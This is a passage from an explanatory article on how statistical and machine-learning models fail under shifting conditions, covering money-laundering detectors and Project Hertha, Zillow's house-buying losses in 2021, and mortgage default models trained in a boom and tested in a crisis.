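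| Graph of one mule bank's accounts | $36,000 in cash in two accounts, both paying the same outside company | Two restaurants with the same supplier |
| Graph of the fourth bank's accounts | Six transfers to one customer, $102,000 in all | A supplier with six customers |
| Payment system linking the banks | The same six transfers and the mules' other transfers, but no cash | A supplier with six customers |
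| All records pooled | Twelve cash deposits just under $10,000, and most of the money reaching one account | Hard to find |

A classifier that judges payments one at a time might receive "cash, $9,000, Tuesday, account open for two years" for a deposit in a laundering scheme. Restaurants make deposits with the same recorded details every week, and the classifier, like a snapshot credit model, must give all these deposits the same score. If one such deposit in a thousand belongs to a scheme, the classifier's best estimate is 0.1% for each of a scheme's twelve deposits. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because twelve deposits by unrelated restaurants have the same total.

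A running total for each account supplies part of the context. A rule that flags more than $15,000 in cash within a month would catch all six mules, but it would also flag many restaurants. The gang could avoid the rule by hiring twelve mules who make one deposit each. Deprez and colleagues note that banks' rules often total the payments between each pair of accounts but not across a group.

The accounts form a graph, but each bank has only part of it. Each of the mules' three banks has records of the cash for only two mules. The fourth bank receives all six transfers but has no record of the cash. The payment system covers every bank, but cash doesn't pass through it.

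The thresholds can also change. In September 2026 the US Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The same month, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. If criminals adjust their deposits to a new limit, a model that has learned to look for amounts just under $10,000 will be looking for the wrong amounts.

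### The shapes a detector looks for

A transaction graph represents accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. In a fan-out, one account pays several others. A detector can find this by counting each account's payees, but employers produce the same pattern on payday. In a fan-in, several accounts pay one, as in the six transfers to the company. This is easiest to spot when the receiving account gets few other payments. *SALT-GNN* (2026) illustrates how a suspicious payment becomes harder to isolate among many normal ones, so a launderer who collects money through a popular shop can hide the transfers among its customers' payments.

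In a scatter-gather, one account pays a set of intermediaries, who all pay the same destination. Each half may look normal on its own. The detector has to follow the money for two steps to establish that the same intermediaries appear in both halves.

A cycle returns money to the account where it started. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which account A sends $1,400 to C by cheque on 3 May, C wires 1,200 Swiss francs to D on 1 June, and D pays A $1,100 by credit card on 7 July. A search for equal amounts moving quickly would miss this cycle. A and C share a bank, which can see all three payments because each one involves A or C. D's bank can't see A's payment to C. In general, a bank can't follow money when it passes between two accounts at other banks.

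Schemes of the same type also vary in the number of intermediaries and the timing of their payments (*BlazingAML*, 2026), so a detector that searches for one exact template will miss many variants.

Deprez and colleagues turned smurfing into a score for each account. Take the accounts it deals with directly, its neighbours, and the accounts that those deal with, its second neighbours. In a pure scatter-gather, every neighbour has a link to every second neighbour, and there are no links within either group. The simpler version of the score, which ignores the direction of payments, is

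$$\text{score} = b - w,$$

where $b$ is the share of possible links between the two groups that exist, and $w$ is the same share for links within the groups. The score runs from −1 to 1.

If a launderer pays six students, who all forward the money to one account, all six possible links between the students and that account exist, so the launderer scores 1. If each student also pays a different landlord, there are seven second neighbours and 12 of the 42 possible links exist, so the score falls to 0.29. A company whose six workers shop at the same supermarket and rent from different landlords gets the same score. The score doesn't use amounts or timing, which might distinguish the two cases.

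Deprez and colleagues found this weakness in tests on simulated networks. The score had an average AUC of 0.875 when they added smurfing schemes that were separate from the rest of the network, and 0.755 when new mules connected existing accounts. When existing accounts served as mules, the average was 0.405, which is worse than chance. A decision tree trained on the scores and links of each account and its neighbours raised this to 0.738. The full method splits the network into communities before scoring, which can remove some unrelated links, but in one dataset this also discarded about a third of the laundering payments.

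Missing data can have a similar effect. If only two of the six students use the launderer's bank, and they pay no landlords, that bank can see two of the six links and computes a score of 0.33 instead of 1. In a simulated network, Deprez and colleagues found that the largest bank could see, on average, 7% of its clients' second-order neighbourhoods (their neighbours and second neighbours), and the 50 largest banks together could see 42%.

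They nevertheless found no evidence that the limited view reduced accuracy. The largest bank's score was worse than chance even with the whole network, so there was little accuracy to lose. The simulated banks were also unrealistic, with a median of four clients each. The experiment therefore can't show how much banks would gain by pooling their records.

### Boosted trees and graph neural networks

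A model can use a graph in two ways. One is to compute features from the graph, such as the number of cycles that pass through an account, and add them to each payment's row for boosted trees, such as XGBoost, to use. The other is to use a graph neural network, which represents each account as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' lists. After two updates, an account's numbers reflect accounts two steps away.

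Altman and colleagues compared the two approaches on AMLworld, their simulator of an economy. Its artificial people and companies pay wages, buy goods and own companies, and some launder money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion. The simulator tracks that money from its source, so every laundering payment is correctly labeled. Altman and colleagues argue that this makes AMLworld better than real data for comparing models, because banks miss much of the laundering in their own records.

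The models were trained on the earliest 60% of payments and tested on the last 20%. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for datasets where laundering was relatively frequent or rare. GIN and PNA are graph neural networks, while LightGBM is another boosted-tree model.

| Model | Small, frequent | Small, rare | Medium, frequent | Medium, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
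| GIN that also updates payments | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| PNA | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| LightGBM with graph features | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| XGBoost with graph features | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

XGBoost did best or tied for best on all four datasets, although PNA came close on two of them without hand-designed features. The features given to XGBoost included information from beyond each individual payment. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on AMLworld using only the details of each payment and obtained an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.71 for their best graph neural network. The two papers' set-ups differ, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that access to the graph matters more than the choice between trees and neural networks.

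That XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.963 but an average precision of only 0.376, a gap similar to that in the example of ten frauds among 10,000 payments.

Altman and colleagues also tested models trained on data where laundering was frequent on data where it was rare. On the small dataset, F1 was zero for PNA and XGBoost and 0.0002 for LightGBM. On the medium dataset, PNA scored 0.37, better than the 0.28 it achieved when trained on data where laundering was rare. The same simulator produced all the data, so a model can fail completely after a shift that looks modest. However, F1 depends on the cutoff for flagging a payment, and a model that ranks payments well can have an F1 of zero if it scores them all below that cutoff. Five more rounds of training on the small dataset raised PNA's F1 to 0.27, so it had probably already learned something useful that didn't show up in F1 at the original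 cutoff.

### Project Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, ran a larger experiment with the Bank of England. They tested how much a payment system could help banks find criminal accounts without using customers' personal data. The BIS Innovation Hub, the institution's research arm, described the experiment in *Project Hertha* (2025) and in a full report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*.

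The team trained a generative model on anonymised bank records and used it to simulate a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

Each simulated bank had full records of its own customers, including their cash transactions. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The team trained XGBoost models on seven types of scheme in the first nine months and tested them on the last three months. This was an out-of-time test for those seven types. The other three types formed an out-of-distribution test, because the models had no labelled examples of them.

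Every model flagged 1% of accounts, so none could improve its results just by flagging more. The table gives the percentage of illicit accounts found. In the combined version, banks used the payment system's risk score as an extra input to their own models.

| | Payment system alone | Banks alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 48% | 52% | 57% |
| Unseen types | 31% | 33% | 41% |
| All types | 39% | 44% | 49% |

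The headline improvements were 12% overall and 26% on unseen types, relative to the banks' own results, or about five and eight percentage points. The report calls the overall gain "material, but small". Even with the payment system's help, banks found a smaller share of the unseen types than they had found of the known types without it.

Performance on unseen types looks like it falls more steeply when measured by average precision, which drops from 0.52 to 0.12 for banks alone. Part of that drop may occur because average precision tends to fall as positives become rarer, and three types probably contain fewer illicit accounts than seven. The fall in accounts found, from 52% to 33%, is easier to interpret.

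Banks did worse when they relied on the extra score instead of their own models. Taking the higher of the two scores helped less than letting their models learn when to use the extra one. The payment system contributed most to detecting schemes with many accounts at different banks, particularly one gather-scatter type (a fan-in followed by a fan-out from the same account), one fan-out type and one fan-in type. It did much worse on schemes that involved few accounts or mixed cash with transfers. Average precision varied from about 1% for one type to around 90% for another, so the overall figures are a poor guide to performance on any particular scheme.

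The team also tried UniTTab, a transformer designed for tables of transactions. For the payment system, it raised average precision on unseen types from 0.10 to 0.23, and on all types from 0.40 to 0.46. For banks alone, it did slightly worse than XGBoost on known types (0.49 against 0.52) but better on unseen ones. Learning directly from sequences of transactions may therefore help most when the scheme is new and the other data are sparse.

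A bank without confirmed past cases might try an unsupervised method, which looks for unusual accounts without needing labelled examples. In Hertha, the payment system's unsupervised model found only 8% of the illicit accounts in known types of crime and 5% in unseen types, compared with 48% and 31% for the supervised model. Between 92% and 95% of its alarms were false, because unusual accounts are common and most of their owners are not criminals.

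Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, obtained much better results with the same anomaly-detection algorithm, Isolation Forest. They gave it features of the group of accounts around each account and tested it on real data from Libra Internet Bank. The 1% of accounts it ranked most anomalous included 79% of those with alerts. But the bank had apparently already found these accounts suspicious, which makes them easier to find than launderers who had escaped notice. Only 600 of the 385,100 accounts were anomalous, so flagging 1% meant flagging more than six accounts for each anomalous one. When only the top 0.2% were flagged, or 1.28 accounts for each anomalous one, the method still found 52%.

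Tariq and colleagues also used common sense to filter the AMLworld data. They removed payment types that launderers rarely use, and accounts with very many payments or counterparties, because these usually belong to legitimate businesses. At their strictest cutoff, recall weighted by the money involved rose from 0.05 to 0.29. However, a launderer who controls a busy business could exploit the rule about accounts to avoid detection.

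### Simulated schemes and real mules

Hertha's unseen schemes shared warning signs with the schemes used in training. One was a stack, in which money passes from one group of accounts through a second to a third. Its warning signs were new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour, rapid movement of funds and dealings with risky countries. All of these appeared in the seven training types, which also included another stack. The unseen cycle had a new shape, but its large cash deposits and matching opposite payments were already in the training schemes. The test therefore shows that models can recognise some new combinations of familiar signs. A method that no expert had thought of could be much harder to detect.

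The simulation also left out business accounts, so it couldn't include the restaurants and company account in the $9,000 example. Its findings apply only to retail payments within one country.

Chen and colleagues argue that when a simulator builds laundering schemes from a few fixed templates, detectors can learn the templates and appear more robust than they are. To test this, they altered AMLworld's schemes by adding intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. A program chose the edits, using feedback from a detector to favour those that made the schemes harder to find. The F1 of one graph neural network fell from 0.64 to 0.50, while that of the per-payment XGBoost model fell only from 0.40 to 0.38 because it had never used the shape of the schemes.

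Edits guided by feedback from a tree-based model also worked against a different kind of detector, lowering the graph neural network's F1 to 0.48, so a launderer may not need to know which model a bank uses. But variety alone did not always make detection harder, since a language model's edits without this feedback raised XGBoost's F1 to 0.46.

Chen and colleagues' own dataset adds a profile of each customer, because a payment that is normal for a wholesaler may be odd for a pensioner. Adding these profiles raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.085 and average precision for all four graph neural networks they tried. But the simulator used the profiles to generate normal payments, so the profiles were bound to be informative, and real customer records are probably less reliable.

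Ahmad and Deodhar studied 94,063 accounts, including 2,488 confirmed mules, using five years of data that an arm of India's central bank released as retail banking activity. Their graph neural network connected accounts through shared addresses, postcodes and counterparties. On held-out accounts, it found 337 of 373 mules with 68 false alarms. LightGBM, which had summaries of each account's own history but no information about its neighbours, found 222 with 58 false alarms.

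Which model was better depended on how many alerts the bank could investigate. Among the 100 accounts each model ranked most suspicious, XGBoost found 99 mules and the graph neural network found 92. Among the top 500, the graph network found 340 and XGBoost found 281. Apparently, some mules are obvious from their own accounts, while others stand out only through their connections. XGBoost received no graph features, so the comparison doesn't show that a neural network was necessary. Letting the network use more neighbours raised its average precision from 0.746 to 0.815, a gain nearly as large as its whole lead over XGBoost.

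Ahmad and Deodhar divided the accounts at random, so members of one mule ring could appear in both the training and test data. The results therefore don't show how well the model would find a new ring. They ended each mule's history the day before investigators flagged the account, and everyone else's the day before their last transaction. This kept the results of investigations out of the data, but the model might have learned to tell mules from other accounts by where their histories ended. Ahmad and Deodhar recommend ending the other accounts' histories on a date set by an event unrelated to their activity.

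The labels are also flawed because mules whom investigators never found count as honest customers, which teaches the model that their behaviour is normal. If the model flags one of them anyway, the test records a false alarm, so some of the 68 false alarms may be mules. The 373 known mules may also be the ones that were easiest to find.

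## Zillow's house-buying business and the turn in prices

The models in the credit and laundering cases sort or rank people and payments. A company that buys houses needs a model that estimates prices, so the model's errors can be measured in dollars. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, used such models to help it buy thousands of homes. It closed the house-buying business in November 2021, after paying more for many homes than it expected to get back. House prices were still rising, but more slowly than before.

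### How Zillow Offers priced a home

Zillow Offers, launched in 2018, bought homes for cash from owners who wanted a quick sale, repaired them and resold them. Companies that do this with pricing algorithms are called iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". Zillow's shareholders later sued, and an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), summarises their account of the pricing. Zillow started from the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's current value, and sent a pricing expert to adjust it. Computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, owners in some markets could get an initial offer based on the Zestimate without an expert adjusting it first.

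The business depended on the last of these steps. On the earnings call explaining the closure, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead (Zillow, 2021). It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home, and to earn a modest return for providing a quick sale rather than betting on the housing market.

Zillow published accuracy figures for the Zestimate, but they cover estimates of current prices, and a model can estimate those accurately and still be wrong about prices months later. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, the median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that were not. Asking prices probably explain part of the gap. Owners who request a cash offer often haven't listed their homes, so the larger figure may better indicate the error in Zillow's starting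 estimate.

Even the figures for current prices may make the model look more accurate than it is. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents evidence that published estimates influence sale prices. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 but its published estimate is $410,000, and the buyer and seller settle on $407,000 because they have both seen the estimate. The estimate was 2.5% too high, but its error measured against the sale price is only 0.7%. The inflated sale price can then enter the data for the next version of the model.

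### What happened in 2021

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made an average return of 5.76% per home, well above its 2% limit. It then began buying homes much faster. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*.

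On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later Zillow (2021) announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also took a $304 million write-down, reducing the recorded value of homes it now expected to sell for less than they had cost. It forecast a return of −5% to −7% per home in the fourth quarter.

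Most of the losses were on homes that Zillow had not yet sold. Its homes division had a gross loss of $237 million in the third quarter. Without the write-down, it would have had a gross profit of $68 million, or 5.7% of revenue, before selling costs and overheads. A manager looking only at completed sales in September could have thought the business was doing well.

Zillow also expected $240 million to $265 million of further inventory losses in the fourth quarter. The write-down for the whole year was $407.9 million, which implies only about $104 million in that quarter. In February Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling homes faster and at a better return than it had expected. Its November forecast therefore seems to have been too pessimistic, only months after its forecasts had been too optimistic. A company closing a business also has reason to estimate its losses cautiously.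 The division still lost $880 million, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022).

Barton gave several reasons for closing the business instead of adjusting the models. Zillow's forecasts had been wrong in both directions by more than it had thought possible, although it had tested the plan on historical data and in simulations. It had struggled to renovate and resell homes quickly enough. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. He thought Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and its operational ones too. His main objection was that the business needed to be much larger to make steady profits, and that growing it would take too much capital and put Zillow at too much risk.

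Simple arithmetic supports his concern about size. If a model's errors on individual homes are independent and typically about 7%, they largely cancel over 9,680 purchases, leaving an average error of about 0.07%. An error in forecasting the whole market affects every home in the same direction, and buying more homes doesn't reduce it. If prices are 4% below forecast, a company with $3.76 billion of homes loses about $150 million. At 20 times that size, it would lose $3 billion, almost as much as the $3.2 billion in cash and investments Zillow held at the time.

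### Two ways to misread a trend

Models can go wrong in opposite directions when prices move quickly. The two examples below illustrate this but do not reconstruct what Zillow built. Zillow disclosed that the Zestimate began using neural networks in 2021 and drew on a deeper history of sales and tax records. The court's summary describes the purpose of the forecasting models but not their design.

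A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training cases with the same answers. Suppose a standard house costs $3,000 for each point of a price index, and the index rose from 100 to 120 during the training period. The tree's last question might be whether the index is above 118. The training cases above that level have an average index of 119, so the tree predicts $357,000 whenever the index is above 118, even if it reaches 200. At an index of 130, the house is worth $390,000, so the prediction is 8.5% too low.

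Averaging many trees doesn't help, because an average can't exceed the highest prediction among them. Boosted trees such as XGBoost add predictions together, so their total can fall outside the range of past prices. But once the index has passed the last threshold in every tree, further increases don't change the prediction.

A model builder can fix this example by training the tree to predict the price divided by the index. That ratio is $3,000 throughout, and multiplying it by 130 gives the right answer. For a resale in December, however, the builder needs December's index, so another model must do the hard part, which is forecasting that index.

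That other model might simply extend the trend. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today and prices have been rising by 1.5% a month. A company plans to resell it in four months and forecasts a price of $424,500. Repairs, upkeep and selling will cost $24,500, so it pays $400,000 and expects to break even. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house sells for $408,100 and the company loses $16,400. That loss is about 4% of what it paid, twice Zillow's 2% limit, even though the price rose every month.

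The same forecasting rule can predict too little growth and later too much. Suppose prices grow by 2%, 5%, 6% and 2% in successive quarters, and a company always expects the last quarter's growth to continue. Its forecasts are three percentage points too low, then one point too low, then four points too high. The first two errors bring unexpected profits on the homes it manages to buy, so the company can easily mistake them for skill.

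Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, described a similar pattern on the call. He said that the company's forecasts had not kept up with rapidly rising prices when it decided to buy faster, and that growth then slowed sharply in a market he still considered strong. A forecast that lagged behind the market could have produced these errors, but so could other methods. The tree example could explain forecasts that were too low during the boom, but not the overpayment that followed.

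### Pressure to buy more homes

The shareholders blamed management more than the algorithm. They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its targets for buying homes and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up. Managers allegedly raised the prices that the algorithm and analysts had produced by adding "overlays". The court's 2022 order describes an average increase of 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021. A later order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), describes increases of up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Both orders summarise allegations without deciding whether they are true.

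The return per home fell from 5.76% in the second quarter to a forecast of −5% to −7% in the fourth, a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. If the claims about the overlays are true, paying 4% to 8% more for the same homes would account for roughly a third to three-quarters of that drop.

However, the overlays and the forecasts may not be separate explanations. Former employees said that Zillow had been underestimating price growth. Adding 5% to an offer corrects a forecast that is 5% too low, but leads to overpayment once the forecast is right. In June Zillow also upgraded the Zestimate to react more quickly to the market, so it may have corrected the same shortfall twice. Adding 5% to every offer is in effect a forecast too, and neither order describes a test of it.

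Parker confirmed part of this story when he said that Zillow chose to buy homes faster after a good first quarter. Buying faster multiplied the cost of any errors in its offers.

### Renovation delays

Zillow first blamed a shortage of workers and materials, and its third-quarter revenue did fall short because it couldn't prepare and resell homes fast enough. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had caused much of the backlog itself by ordering less work and paying lower rates, which led contractors to turn down jobs.

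Delay is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses. Most of the further losses that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter were on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Zillow already expected to resell those homes for less than it would pay, even though no contractor had fallen behind on them.

Delays can still make a bad forecast worse. Suppose the house in the earlier example takes two extra months to sell, and each month costs $4,000 in upkeep and interest. If prices rise by 1.5% a month, the house gains $12,800 in value and the company makes $4,800 from the delay. If prices rise by 0.5% a month, the house gains $4,100 and the company loses $3,900. A backlog that was harmless or even profitable during the boom would therefore have started to lose money when growth slowed.

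### Sellers who know more than the model

An owner knows about problems the algorithm may miss, such as a damp basement or noise from next door. Suppose a model values two houses at $400,000 each because their records look identical, but one is worth $420,000 and the other $380,000. The model's average error is zero. If the company offers $400,000 for each, the owner of the better house may refuse while the owner of the worse one accepts, and the company loses $20,000 on the only house it buys. This is adverse selection, in which the owners who accept are disproportionately those who were offered too much. Testing the model on a random hold-out set of homes wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures errors on all homes rather than only those whose owners accept.

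Lowering the offer to $380,000 would stop the loss on that house but make the offer even less attractive to the other owner. Owners of any houses with worse hidden faults would still accept, and the company might have to cut its offers again.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2022). They found that iBuyers earned a spread of about 5% between buying and selling prices, and that a simple model based on a home's recorded features explained those prices well. The companies also favoured markets where homes sold quickly and were easy to value. A slower purchase would let the buyer learn more about a home, but sellers are paying for speed. One of the researchers, writing for Columbia Business School, says that a valuation error just above 5% can attract enough problem homes to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. According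 to Stanford GSB, the data came from 2013 to 2018, so the researchers had identified this weakness before Zillow's losses.

The Zestimate's median error of 7.26% for unlisted homes looks worse than that threshold, but the comparison is rough because the researchers may have measured error differently and Zillow's pricing experts could correct some of the model's mistakes. Adverse selection could explain the low acceptance rate of about 10%, but so could owners asking for offers out of curiosity or to compare them with an agent's estimate.

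Adverse selection also does not explain the timing well. Sellers knew more than Zillow in the second quarter too, when the company made unusually high returns. Higher offers should have attracted more owners of good homes and so reduced the share of homes with hidden faults. Adverse selection may have worsened in the markets where Zillow removed the pricing expert from the initial offer, but by how much is unknown. It was probably a steady cost that rapid price growth had masked.

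### A competitor in the same market

The slowdown also affected other iBuyers. The median markup between their buying and selling prices fell from 6.7% in the second quarter of 2021 to 1.8% in the third, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, and in several cities the typical home sold at a loss. Zillow made more than a third of the industry's 27,244 purchases that quarter, but other iBuyers were buying in similar conditions.

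Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, bought about 15,000 homes in that quarter, reported a gross profit of about 9% of revenue, and kept buying after Zillow left. The slowdown of 2021 therefore can't fully explain Zillow's losses, and Zillow's offers, timing or choice of homes probably made them worse. But in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen steeply and prices had begun to fall in many cities, Opendoor also wrote down its homes by more than $500 million.

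Zillow's failure is good evidence that an accurate estimate of today's price doesn't protect a company from a bad forecast, and that tests on historical data can fail to show how a model will perform in a market unlike any in that data. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the loss came from the algorithm, because prices, offers, purchase volumes and renovation work all changed within about six months and outsiders can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A trial might have made more of the company's records public, but in October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the shareholders' case without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A judge must still approve the deal. Zillow could compare the algorithm's original price for each home with the price it paid and the price it sold for. Outsiders can run more controlled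 tests with mortgage records, by training a model to predict defaults on loans from a boom and testing it on loans from a crisis.

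## Mortgage default models trained in a boom and tested in a crisis

American mortgage records suit such a test because default rates varied widely with the year a loan was made. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) studied millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. It counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or faced foreclosure within two years, or if the lender wrote the loan off. About 12% of the loans made in 2007 defaulted, compared with 1.4% of home-purchase loans made in 2015.

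Kiefer and Mayock trained two kinds of model on one year's loans and tested them on loans from other years. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate outside the year they were trained on.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $X$ stand for what a lender records about a borrower, such as credit score, income and deposit, and let $Y$ be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to break down their joint distribution:

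$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies shifts by which of these parts change and which stay fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, who applies | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A lender attracts more buyers with small deposits, who default as often as such buyers did before |
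| Prior probability shift | $P(Y)$, how often people default | $P(X\mid Y)$ | Defaults double, but the defaulters have the same mix of scores and deposits as earlier defaulters, and so do the good payers |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$, what a profile implies | Sometimes $P(X)$ | A credit score of 700 and a 10% deposit used to mean a 1% risk and now mean 4% |

Covariate shift does not harm a model that has learned the true risk of every borrower profile, but few models have. If the training data contained only a handful of buyers with small deposits, the model may estimate their risk poorly, and the lender now has many more such buyers.

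A prior probability shift has an exact correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) derives from Bayes' theorem. If $p$ is a borrower's old probability of default, $p'$ the new one, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ the old and new default rates, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When the default rate rises from 1% to 7%, the odds of default rise by a factor of about 7.5, and a lender can correct every prediction by multiplying its odds by that number. The ranking of borrowers needs no correction, because AUC compares a random defaulter with a random good payer and so depends only on $P(X\mid Y)$, which hasn't changed.

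Concept shift has no such formula, because the relationship between profile and outcome has changed in some unknown way. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) identifies sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe a subtler cause in *The failure of models that predict failure*. As American lenders sold more of their subprime mortgages to investors, they had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported, even when unreported facts pointed to a weaker borrower. Borrowers with the same reported profile were then riskier than before.

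That can't be the whole explanation, because Kiefer and Mayock found that models also failed on loans made after 2008, when this kind of sale had almost disappeared. They argue that a borrower's profile does little to predict what will happen to jobs and house prices after the loan is made. Suppose a buyer puts 10% down on a $300,000 house, owes $270,000, and then loses her job. If prices have risen by 10%, she can sell the house for $330,000 and repay the loan. If prices have fallen by 20%, a sale leaves her $30,000 short, and she may well default, even though her application was the same.

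### Good ranking with the wrong probabilities

Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a 0.5% risk of default and the other half 1.5%, and its model predicts both figures correctly. Then a recession multiplies everyone's risk by seven, raising the average from 1% to 7%. The model's predictions are now seven times too low for every borrower, but its AUC barely changes (from 0.626 to 0.634) because it still ranks the riskier half above the safer half. A lender that declines anyone with a predicted risk above 2% would still approve everyone, and on 10,000 loans it would expect 100 defaults but get 700.

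Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found a milder case in Lending Club's data. They trained three types of model on loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. AUC was slightly higher on the 2016 loans than on held-out loans from 2013, but the predicted probabilities missed the observed default rates by seven to eight percentage points on average. Multiplying every borrower's predicted odds of default by the same factor removed 64% to 93% of that error.

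This pattern looks like a prior probability shift, and another check supports this. When Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on 2016 loans, AUC on the same test loans rose by only 0.008 to 0.016, so the older models had lost little of their ability to rank borrowers. But these checks weren't very sensitive. When the researchers changed some labels to imitate a concept shift, the checks responded clearly only to the largest change, and only for random forests. The cause of the higher default rate is also uncertain, because this dataset too contains only loans whose outcome was already settled.

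A lender couldn't have made this correction in time, because the correction requires the default rate of the 2016 loans. Even if the lender knew that rate, there may be more than one way to adjust its predictions to match the new average, as Tasche (2025) notes in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*. In the example above, multiplying by seven gives risks of 3.5% and 10.5%, while adding six percentage points gives 6.5% and 7.5%. Both methods average 7% and keep the borrowers in the same order of risk, but they imply very different interest rates for the safer borrowers. To choose between them, the lender has to assume something about the kind of shift.

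Kiefer and Mayock therefore judged their models by comparing the number of defaults predicted with the number that occurred, instead of by AUC. They cite a study by An and colleagues, whose model of subprime loans from 2003 predicted about 40% too few defaults among loans from 2006. Kiefer and Mayock also trained models on loans from a mixture of good and bad years, which generally made the logistic regressions more stable but did little for the random forests.

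### Tan's boom-to-crisis experiment

Tan tested whether a model could use economic statistics that were already public to adjust to a crisis before the defaults occurred. He examined Fannie Mae's records of loans made from 2004 to 2010 and predicted, when each loan was twelve months old, whether the borrower would fall 90 days behind in the next two years. Borrowers fell that far behind on 1.3% of the loans from 2004, 9.8% of those from 2007 and 0.4% of those from 2010. He trained his models on loans from 2004 and 2005 and tested them on 134,556 loans from 2007 to 2009.

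The training data extended past the boom. Each loan's outcome was tracked for three years, so the data on loans made in late 2005 ran to late 2008. A lender assessing the first 2007 loans in early 2008 would not yet have had all of these outcomes.

Tan's baseline model combined facts from the loan application with hand-designed summaries of six monthly series, including how far behind the borrower was and how much of the loan remained. Its AUC was about 0.885 on randomly held-out loans and 0.857 on the crisis loans. He then tried several additions to the baseline.

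He began with learned summaries of each borrower's history, like those he had tried on credit card data. In an earlier version with only three monthly series, the summaries seemed to help or hurt depending on the random numbers used in training. With six series, their effect was close to zero. The three extra series did help, raising the baseline's AUC on crisis loans by 0.016.

Tan next added the national unemployment rate and the yearly change in house prices as ordinary inputs. This made the crisis predictions slightly worse. He attributes the loss to decision trees that had set their thresholds during the boom, when unemployment was between 4.4% and 5.6%. In the crisis it reached 10%, and house prices fell by 13% in a year. The trees had not been trained on such values, much like a tree whose last split on a price index is at 118 and which cannot distinguish between values beyond it.

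Finally, he used the same two series to change how the model accumulates a borrower's history. His original running total fades at a constant rate. In simplified form, the new one is

$$e_t = a(z_t)\,e_{t-1} + c(z_t)\,g(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the borrower's record in month $t$, such as the number of payments she is behind, and $z_t$ contains the two economic series. The function $a$ sets how much of the past carries over, and $c$ sets how heavily new trouble counts. Suppose a borrower is one payment behind in January, up to date in February and one behind again in March, and let $g(x)=x$. With $a=0.5$ and $c=1$ in good times, her total in March is 1.25. With $a=0.8$ and $c=2$ in a downturn, it is 3.28. The score remains monotone, because falling further behind doesn't change the unemployment rate and so can't alter $a$ or $c$.

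| Addition to the baseline | Change in AUC, random hold-out | Change in AUC, crisis loans |
|---|---|---|
| Learned summaries of history | Within 0.002 of zero | Within 0.002 of zero |
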